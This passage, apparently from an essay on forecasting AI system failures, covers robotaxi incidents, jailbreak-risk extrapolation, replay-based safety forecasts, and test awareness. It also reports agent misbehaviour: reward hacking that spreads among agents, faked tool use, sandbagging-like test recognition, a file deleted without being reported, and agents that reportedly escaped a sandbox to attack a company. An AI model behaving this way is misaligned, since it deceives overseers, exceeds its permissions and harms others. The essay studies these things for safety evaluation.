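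The dragging had a different cause. According to Cruise, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the system did not recognize that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Neither Cruise nor Koopman states whether the collision detector was learned. The full technical analysis may contain the answer, but the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School points out that Cruise released it only with heavy redactions (Stanford CIS, 2024).

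Anyone who knew the rule could have worked out that the taxi might pull over after any collision it classified as a side impact, including one that left a person under the car, even though nobody could have predicted this particular chain of events. The detector's mistake was harder to foresee, but the lidar's poor view of the area right next to the vehicle was a warning sign, and a test with a dummy might have exposed the problem.

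Cruise staff argued that tracking the woman was impractical, using the words "insane hypothetical". Koopman describes a simpler way to reach a similar state, in which the woman sees the other car coming and runs back into the taxi's lane. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. Its description of the defect, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers a whole class of states. After certain collisions, the software could make a vehicle pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

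Engineers had designed the pullover response, and the software applied it to a situation it had misidentified. A theory of how a learned policy generalizes would therefore have helped little in predicting the dragging.

### Dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

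*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) is Waymo's own account of how its cars handled a large power outage. Waymo designed the cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, and so many did so at once that the requests backed up and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The confirmation protocol dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller outages.

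Success in small outages was a poor guide because delays keep growing once requests arrive faster than the company can answer them. Suppose it can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive per minute, few cars wait long. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by 2 per minute, and after an hour a new request waits 12 minutes. The outcome depends on which side of this threshold the system is on, as it did for the controllers whose outer slopes differed by a few percent.

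Waymo does not disclose in this account how much of the driving system is learned. The company could predict what one car would do at one dark traffic signal, since that was a familiar case. To predict the gridlock, a forecaster would have needed to know the number of cars, the share of dark signals that trigger a request, and the capacity to answer those requests. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis blocked others, which may be hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

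Waymo cites more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. This is a large sample of ordinary traffic, but it may include very few examples of any particular emergency. An emergency that arises once in 10 million miles would have occurred about 10 times. Even if the cars handled all 10 well, their failure rate in that emergency could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Extrapolating to the worst request

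Language models answer so many requests that developers can study rare failures statistically. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of requests in six steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior, for example by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
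3. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect that ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, at the upper end.
4. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.
5. Among n requests, the highest score should be near the level that one request in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
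6. Convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | p for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
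| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests would have measurements only for the top two rows and would have to extrapolate the rest.

The combined risk from many requests can be high even when each request carries little risk. If each of 10,000 requests has a 0.01% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the combined risk.

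One study tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used tests with 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more worrying error because they give developers false confidence.

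The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool of AI-generated requests, so their "deployment" was a larger test. In real use, the distribution can shift because attackers adapt to the model and users put new models to new uses.

Even when the distribution of requests stays the same, the test may miss the most dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 100,000 puts the model in a situation where it misbehaves half the time. A test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing no such request, and the fitted line would then show no sign of the danger.

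### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares forecasts of a new model's misbehavior with its behavior after release. To make the forecasts, the researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An AI grader then counts how often the responses show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

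Like the relay tests with simulated robots, this method makes one agent continue from states another agent helped create. Here, switching agents caused little error. For GPT-5.4, using its predecessor's conversations would by itself have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error.

Across three releases, the replay method's forecast rates of misbehavior had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast can achieve a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. A more demanding test is whether the method predicts better than a baseline that assumes every rate will stay as it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the method beat this baseline on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better than the baseline's.

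The forecasting method did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error than the no-change baseline in 8 of 11 such cases. In a comparison across releases, it also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while predictions based on a set of prompts that had caused trouble before were correct in 7. But forecasters do not know in advance which rates will change, so it is hard to know beforehand when to rely on the method.

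The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between their replay setup and the real product. Forecasters can test the exact model that will be released and still be wrong because the simulated state lacks something that influences the model.

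Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay, like any limited sample, can miss rare disasters. Old conversations may also never prompt a new model to use abilities its predecessor lacked.

### When the test is recognizable

Another advantage of real conversations is that they do not look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also measured how often its reasoning during the work was about how someone might be overseeing or grading it, which they call *metagaming*.

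| Where the transcript came from | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The model recognized tests mostly from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. Recognizing a test when asked doesn't mean the model will think about it unprompted, and in the mathematics problems it rarely did.

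If a model can tell tests from real use, its test results don't determine how it will behave in real use. A policy that behaves well everywhere would get the same scores as one that behaves well only when the input looks like a test. Deployment would remain an untested kind of state no matter how many tests the developer ran. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Hsu and Arnesen's study and the quick experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that how much this awareness matters varies with the model and the cue.

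Replayed conversations avoid most of this problem, but they contain few high-stakes situations because users rarely give a chatbot control of a power plant or evidence of a crime. A developer who wants to know what a model would do in such a situation usually has to stage it, and the staging may reveal that it is a test.

More realistic simulations may help. Williams and colleagues also replayed coding work by OpenAI's own employees, using another model to simulate the tools that the agent called. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown only two versions of the end of a session, one real and one simulated, and at first mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of cases. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, the matching code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network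 services. They tested the technique on ordinary coding work, not on invented emergencies.

### Agents that see each other's work

Companies increasingly deploy agents in groups, which creates states that tests of a single agent never reach. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking (cheating to pass an automated check) with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that the checker had accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

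Seeing a cheat accepted also made agents more likely to cheat on new problems. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a later, different task that showed no record of anyone else's work, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A forecast based on isolated agents would be badly wrong for some groups, even though the models' weights are the same.

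*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Testing the agents one at a time would have produced no data on how an agent behaves when it can read messages from a thousand others, though this incident does not establish that the messages caused the attack.

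### Differences between models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published measurements from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

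| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models differ too much for a general prediction about "AI agents" to be of much use. A forecast of 20% for every model would be 25 times too high for GPT-6.2 Astra and only about a third of the actual rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Knowing the developer is not enough, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. In the studies of spillover, one model's behavior was a good guide to another's when both had learned from the same examples, but different companies train their models very differently.

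Small differences in the tracker mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios are staged, so a model may have a low rate partly because it recognizes that it is being tested. A good score for cheating also doesn't imply a good score for other dangers. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

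The differences were smaller when the British government's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. It also believes that cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is.

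### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can rarely test that explanation, because companies usually keep the training recipes of their leading models secret. They can see that one model cheats far more than another, but not which data, rewards or training stages caused the difference. Without the recipes, they also cannot apply a method like latent policy gradients.

Collections of incidents suffer from selective reporting. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, and warns that the events are unverified. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the reports as severe. This figure can't be converted into a risk per task, because nobody counted the sessions without problems, and people are presumably more likely to post about a deleted database than about a minor annoyance.

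Expert collections are selective too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the evaluation group METR, includes only some of the cheating attempts the group found in its own tests. None of the listed agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that did either would be less likely to appear on the list.

Mandatory crash reports can be incomplete. Koopman notes that Cruise's reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash covered the collision but did not mention that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian, which was the taxi's most harmful action. The 30-day report included the dragging.

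Developers also change their systems in response to incidents. Cruise updated its collision software after the crash, and Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts. The best-documented failures therefore often involve a version that is no longer in use. A forecaster has to judge whether the change fixed the system's behavior in a whole class of states or only in the one where the incident occurred.
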